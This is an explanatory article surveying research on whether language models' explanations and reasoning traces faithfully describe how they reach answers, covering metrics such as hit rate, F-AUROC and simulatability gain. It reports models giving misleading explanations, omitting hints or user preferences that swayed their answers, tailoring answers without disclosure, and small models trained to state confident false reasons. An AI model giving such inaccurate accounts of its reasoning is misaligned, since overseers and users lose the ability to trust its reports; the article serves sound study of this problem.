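In one question, Qwen2.5-72B had to judge how a description of a teacher warning her students in a museum relates to the statement that she wants her class to enjoy a field trip. It was certain that the description neither supports nor contradicts the statement. When researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model gave a 97% probability to "contradicts", and its explanation mentioned "exultantly". In another question, calling a building "greyish" changed the model's answer about whether a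 man was outdoors, but its explanation didn't mention the colour.

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. An explanation that repeats the whole question always gets a perfect hit rate. Suppose researchers insert one word into each of 100 questions, and 10 of those words change the model's answer. The table compares three ways of writing the explanations. The last column shows how uncertain a reader still is about whether an inserted word changed the answer after learning whether the explanation mentions it.

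| Explanations | Mentioned, of the 10 words that mattered | Mentioned, of the 90 that didn't | Hit rate | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole question | 10 | 90 | 100% | 0.47 bits |
| Mention no inserted words | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.47 bits |
| Mention words selectively | 8 | 9 | 80% | 0.31 bits |

If an explanation repeats the question or mentions none of the inserted words, the reader still knows only that one inserted word in ten matters. The selective explanations have a lower hit rate than repeating the question, but they are the only ones that help, because a mentioned word has a 47% chance of having mattered and an unmentioned word has a 2% chance.

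### How correlation scores depend on length

One remedy is to correlate whether the explanation mentions a word with whether that word changed the answer. The correlation is positive only if explanations are more likely to mention words that changed the answer than words that didn't, so repeating the question no longer helps. Siegel and colleagues prove that explanations with no statistical link to which words changed the answer can't score above zero on this test.

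But the correlation also depends on how many of the inserted words matter. The next table compares short and long explanations written by a model. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless words that the explanations mention.

| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 40% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 20% |
| Correlation if 50% of inserted words change the answer | 0.47 | 0.60 |
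| Correlation if 1.4% of inserted words change the answer | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The explanations in the last two rows are equally selective, but long explanations are better in one row and short explanations are better in the other. When few words matter, most of the words a long explanation mentions don't matter, and these mentions dominate the correlation.

Inserting a word changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer 1.4% of the time on a dataset where the model must find the sentence that violates common sense. On the correlation tests, this model looked more faithful when the researchers asked for concise explanations than when they asked for comprehensive ones. The rarity of changed answers had its strongest effect on the common-sense dataset.

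Short explanations have a real advantage for someone who cares about these particular words. If 1.4% of words matter, the rates in the table imply that a word mentioned in a short explanation has a 22% chance of having mattered, compared with 5% for a long one. But so few words mattered because the researchers inserted random ones. The words in a real question usually matter more often, and long explanations might then be more useful.

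To remove this dependence, Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate for each length and measure the area under the outer edge of the points. This area, called F-AUROC, is 0.5 if the explanations carry no information and 1 if they are perfect. The short explanations in the table would score 0.69 alone, and the long ones 0.80. A model that can write both kinds on request scores 0.83, because the reader can choose between them.

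### Larger models, trained models and shorter texts

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models in a family were more faithful than smaller ones. Every faithfulness score rose with accuracy on the underlying tasks, and F-AUROC had the strongest association. Larger versions of Qwen 2.5 had more hits and fewer false alarms at comparable settings, which changing the length of explanations can't achieve alone.

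Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, let the researchers control the length of explanations but did not clearly improve the best available combinations of hits and false alarms. Untuned models imitated explanations written by people. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, these imitations were shorter than the tuned models' explanations and scored higher. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, they were longer and scored lower. Because the shorter explanations scored higher on both datasets, length may account for part of the apparent effect of tuning.

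The word-insertion test inserts only adjectives and adverbs, and it searches the explanation for the exact word inserted, so it counts a synonym as an omission and "the colour is irrelevant" as a mention. Like the deletion test, it misses redundant reasons, such as a guarantor for a loan applicant who already has a job and savings. Siegel and colleagues also warn that a model may look faithful on ordinary tasks only because it has learned to write plausible explanations, and the plausible reason happens to be the real one.

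A score can also favour brevity too much. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that extracts the concepts an explanation mentions, checks whether each one plays a part in the model's internal processing, and scores the explanation by the share that do. If an answer depends on a job and savings, an explanation that mentions only the job scores 100%, while one that mentions the job, the savings and an irrelevant phone call scores 67%. The score doesn't penalise omissions, so the safest strategy is to mention only one concept that certainly matters. The hit rate, by contrast, favours length too much.

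This weakness matters less in Bhan and colleagues' main experiment, where each explanation has one concept to check. To name the country of the director of the film *Persona*, for example, a model has to identify the director first. They checked whether this intermediate concept, as named in the explanation, appeared in the model's internal representations. When the final answer was right, they found it in 48% of cases for the smallest Gemma 2 model and 69% for the largest. When the answer was wrong, the rate showed no clear trend with model size.

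### Shortening explanations of science questions

Researchers can also ask a model to shorten its explanation and test whether the shorter version still supports the answer. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026) did this in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*. Seven language models answered 2,590 school science questions from the ARC Challenge dataset and explained their answers. The models then rewrote each explanation nine times, with word limits that cut its length by 10% to 90%.

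A separate, smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, read the question, the four options and the explanation. The researchers define sufficiency as the probability this model gives to the correct option. They masked option letters and any answer text copied into the explanation, so that it couldn't simply state the answer. They also translated the questions into Persian, for which language models have less training data.

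| | English | Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency without any explanation | 80.7% | 72.8% |
| Sufficiency with full explanations, lowest to highest of seven models | 81.8% to 87.3% | 66.1% to 79.2% |
| Accuracy without any explanation | 71.2% | 47.9% |
| Accuracy with full explanations, lowest to highest | 85.0% to 90.7% | 69.2% to 82.6% |

Sufficiency and accuracy both fell as the explanations got shorter, and they fell faster in Persian. The size of the drop depended on the model, and there was no single length at which explanations stopped working. In English, accuracy with explanations from DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini was still above 84% after a 90% cut, while for Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.1 it fell from about 90% to below 75%. In Persian, the meaning of the explanations drifted more sharply after a cut of about 40%. After a 90% cut, sufficiency was still above 66% for Gemini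 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, but it fell more steeply for Cohere Command R and Mistral Small 3.1.

Full explanations raised sufficiency in English by at most 6.6 percentage points, so shortening them could not remove much. In Persian, the full explanations from Command R and Mistral Small left the reader with a lower probability for the correct option than no explanation at all. However, the Persian baseline of 72.8% looks too high, because the reader chose the correct option for only 47.9% of questions. Even if it gave the correct option 100% whenever it was right, it would have had to give it an average of 48% whenever it was wrong, and an option it didn't choose can have at most 50%.

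In this study, an explanation is sufficient if it supports the correct answer, even if it is not faithful to the model. A model might choose option C because C is often correct, then write a sound paragraph about photosynthesis that scores well but misdescribes how it chose. If another model chose the wrong option because it had learned that plants take in oxygen to make sugar, and gave that as its reason, its faithful explanation would score badly. The results show that explanations can often be much shorter and still support the correct answer, but not whether the shortened explanations describe how the model chose its answer.

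### Predicting answers to related questions

A more direct test of faithfulness is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. This resembles rebuilding predictors from importance scores, except that the observer reads a text. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

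The model might judge from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. An observer, which is another language model, then sees the profile of a similar patient from the same dataset, who differs in at most two features. It predicts the first model's answer for this patient, once without reading the explanation and once after reading it. The score, called normalised simulatability gain, is

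(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

The gain is the share of the observer's errors that the explanations correct. If the observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

The score on this test doesn't penalise length, although repeating the whole question doesn't help, because the observer can already see it. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) point out in *ALMANACS*, an earlier, similar benchmark, that such tests don't reward minimal explanations. A copy of all the model's parameters would allow perfect prediction but give a person almost no understanding. A large gain is evidence that a text contains useful information, but not that the text is as short as it could be.

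Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37% averaged over five observers and seven datasets. The average gain was 6% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars and 43% on diabetes diagnosis. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, this inconsistency limited the possible gain to 78%, and the measured gain was 36%.

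The explanations also caused errors. For the models that Mayne and colleagues list, between 6% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, so the short, clear principle it had stated doesn't describe its choices.

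Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, so a writer with no access to the model's internals could provide around nine tenths of the gain. The remainder is evidence that models' explanations contain information about the model that outsiders can't infer from the answer, but the explanations are useful mostly because they give a reasonable account of why anyone might give that answer.

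In *ALMANACS*, no explanation method did better on average than the control without explanations. That benchmark used two much weaker models, and the observer saw explanations only for questions deliberately different from the ones it had to predict. The newer result doesn't contradict it, since explanations from better models may help with similar cases but not with unfamiliar ones.

The effect of model size was weaker in the newer study than in Siegel and colleagues' study. Gains rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models.

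A short explanation can be completely false even when the model reliably follows a simple rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions using planted rules that each depended on one to four of ten fields. They trained some models to add a short, correct reason, such as "yes, because oversight_level = Low, logging = Off, and risk_estimation > 70", and others to give an equally confident reason in the same format, based only on fields that the real rule didn't use.

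When the reasons were correct, observers who read them predicted new decisions at least as well as observers given the output of any tool for examining the model's internals. When the reasons were false, the best of those tools improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points over seeing only the decisions. The researchers created the mismatch between reasons and decisions on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often it arises in ordinary training. It does show that the length or confidence of a reason can't be used to decide whether it is true.

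### Adding detail until the text is precise enough

In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) start with a brief explanation and lengthen it until it passes a test, instead of shortening a long one. A language model writes the explanations, which describe mathematical formulas that a program has fitted to data. This makes them much easier to check than a model's explanations of itself.

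1. One copy of a language model, Llama 3 8B, reads the formula and describes it in words at the lowest of five levels of detail.
2. Another copy reads only the description and tries to write down the formula.
3. A program compares the two formulas on 200 random inputs. The description passes if the largest difference is at most 2% of the standard deviation of the data.
4. If the description fails, the process repeats at the next level.

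The levels range from an overall trend, to the direction and relative size of each term, to a full mathematical account of every term. A formula's size is the number of variables, constants and operations in it.

| Source of the formulas | Size | Descriptions that passed at some level | Median level needed (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical data on diabetes | 9–13 | 80% | 1 |
| Friedman #1, a synthetic benchmark | 12–17 | 62% | 2 |
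| Friedman #2, a synthetic benchmark | 3 | 100% | 1 |
| Synthetic polynomial | 7 | 88% | 2 |
| Synthetic trigonometric data | 5–17 | 90% | 1 |

Over 250 runs, 84% of descriptions passed at some level of detail, and 57% passed at one of the two lowest levels. Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28, so size accounted for about 8% of the variation. On four of the five datasets, the level needed varied more between repeated attempts to describe the same formula than between formulas. The length of the shortest passing description therefore depends heavily on the writer and the reader, and partly on chance.

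The levels are also a poor measure of length. A description of 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ that gives only the direction of each term would say that both inputs raise the result. That is equally true of x₁ + x₂, so the description couldn't pass such a strict test. Descriptions of formulas like this that passed at the second level must have included numbers that the level didn't require, unless the reader guessed them. Counting the words in these descriptions would show whether they were short.

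Even so, passing the test is a good reason to trust a brief description, because a wrong one would usually fail. But passing is evidence only that the description matches the fitted formula, not that the formula matches the data. On the trigonometric data, the formulas explained at most 30% of the variation, yet 90% of their descriptions passed. For Friedman #2, the program found x₁ × x₂, which fits almost perfectly but is much simpler than the formula that generated the data. An accurate description of that product would still leave out part of how the data arose.

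### Whether longer reasoning reveals more

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, which may be thousands of words long. To test whether the trace includes what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

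In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude's reasoning traces mentioned the hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, and that the unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones. The difference in length is surprising if we expect explanations that omit an influence to be shorter. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dispute over how length relates to faithfulness, since other researchers had suggested that penalising length might itself make responses unfaithful.

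More recently, Young ran the hint test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 40% to 90% between models, but there was no consistent link between the length of a trace and its faithfulness.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares models' reasoning traces with the much shorter answers that users see. Young searched both texts for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint.

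| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answer would have missed the hint's influence in most cases, which seems to be strong evidence that the longer text reveals more. However, the search counted words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which a text of several thousand words may contain for other reasons. Like the hit rate for inserted words, this count makes no allowance for false alarms. False alarms probably don't explain the whole gap, because it is large and also appeared for hints about leaked or stolen information, where the search terms are more distinctive. Among the traces themselves, length barely mattered, with a correlation of 0.064.

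Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) varied how much some models reasoned, which tests cause and effect better than comparing traces that happen to differ in length. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, they gave models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and selected the answers that matched those preferences. They then measured how often the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer, and did not count traces that only mentioned the user's views.

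For GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, more reasoning led to more disclosure in every condition. In one condition, the disclosure rate rose from 0.15 at low effort to 0.60 at medium and 0.82 at high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling did not show the same consistent improvement, but the researchers ran those models only at high settings, so they could have missed any benefit of moving from very little reasoning to a moderate amount.

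All 15 models in the study disclosed their tailoring less often when the preference came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. For GPT-OSS, more effort reduced undisclosed tailoring, but the difference between the two sources remained.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) instead changes a step in the reasoning and measures whether the final answer changes too. Longer traces were no more likely to affect the answer, and on general-knowledge questions, answers with longer traces changed less. When the researchers forced a model to start from the premise that people aren't causing climate change, its final answer was almost the same as before. The paper treats this as a sign that the reasoning merely justifies an answer the model already had. That is a fair reading if the trace never mentions the contradiction. But if the trace openly rejects the false premise,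 faithful reasoning should lead to the same answer.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found no simple relationship with length, but it defines a faithful trace as one that expresses the right amount of confidence. Such a trace could still leave out the influence of a hint.

### Why the findings point in different directions

Unfaithful traces could be longer on average because they come from harder questions, even if writing more always makes a trace more faithful. Models tend to write more about hard questions, and the survey cites experiments in which they were less faithful on harder problems. For example, a researcher might collect 200 traces that acknowledge a hint at the following rates.

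| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 48 of 80 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Hard questions | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All questions | 52 of 100 (52%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

Long traces are more faithful than short ones on both easy and hard questions, but less faithful overall, because most long traces are about hard questions, where traces are less faithful. Anthropic's comparison of trace lengths and the experiment with GPT-OSS could therefore both be right. Anthropic compared traces that a model wrote under the same instructions, while the GPT-OSS experiment varied the amount of reasoning on the same questions.

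*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that models can keep writing long after they have settled on one. Young cites an estimate that the text has less and less influence on the answer after the first 70% to 85% of a trace. More words could therefore reveal more while the model is still working out the answer, but add nothing after that. The later text might still raise the score on a test that counts mentions, but it would not on a test that changes steps and measures the effect.

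Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) separate length from these other properties in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. They divide a trace into steps and identify which earlier steps are enough to derive each one. They measure how much the model's probability for each step depends on those supporting steps and how much on the rest of the earlier text. They define unfaithfulness as the share that comes from the rest, and inefficiency as the share that belongs to steps that never lead to the answer.

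A three-step trace with 4 bits of dependence in total, 3 of them from text outside the stated support, would be short but 75% unfaithful. A twelve-step trace with 10 bits, 1 from outside the stated support and 4 from a detour, would be 10% unfaithful and 40% inefficient. Removing the detour would shorten the trace and could make it more efficient without making it more faithful.

Liu, Zhang and Lei found that, on mathematical problems and questions that need several facts, models were consistently less certain of an answer when it depended more on text outside its stated support. Neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently related to whether the answer was right. Their measure may count some harmless dependence as unfaithful, since a step can borrow wording from an earlier sentence without using that sentence as a reason.
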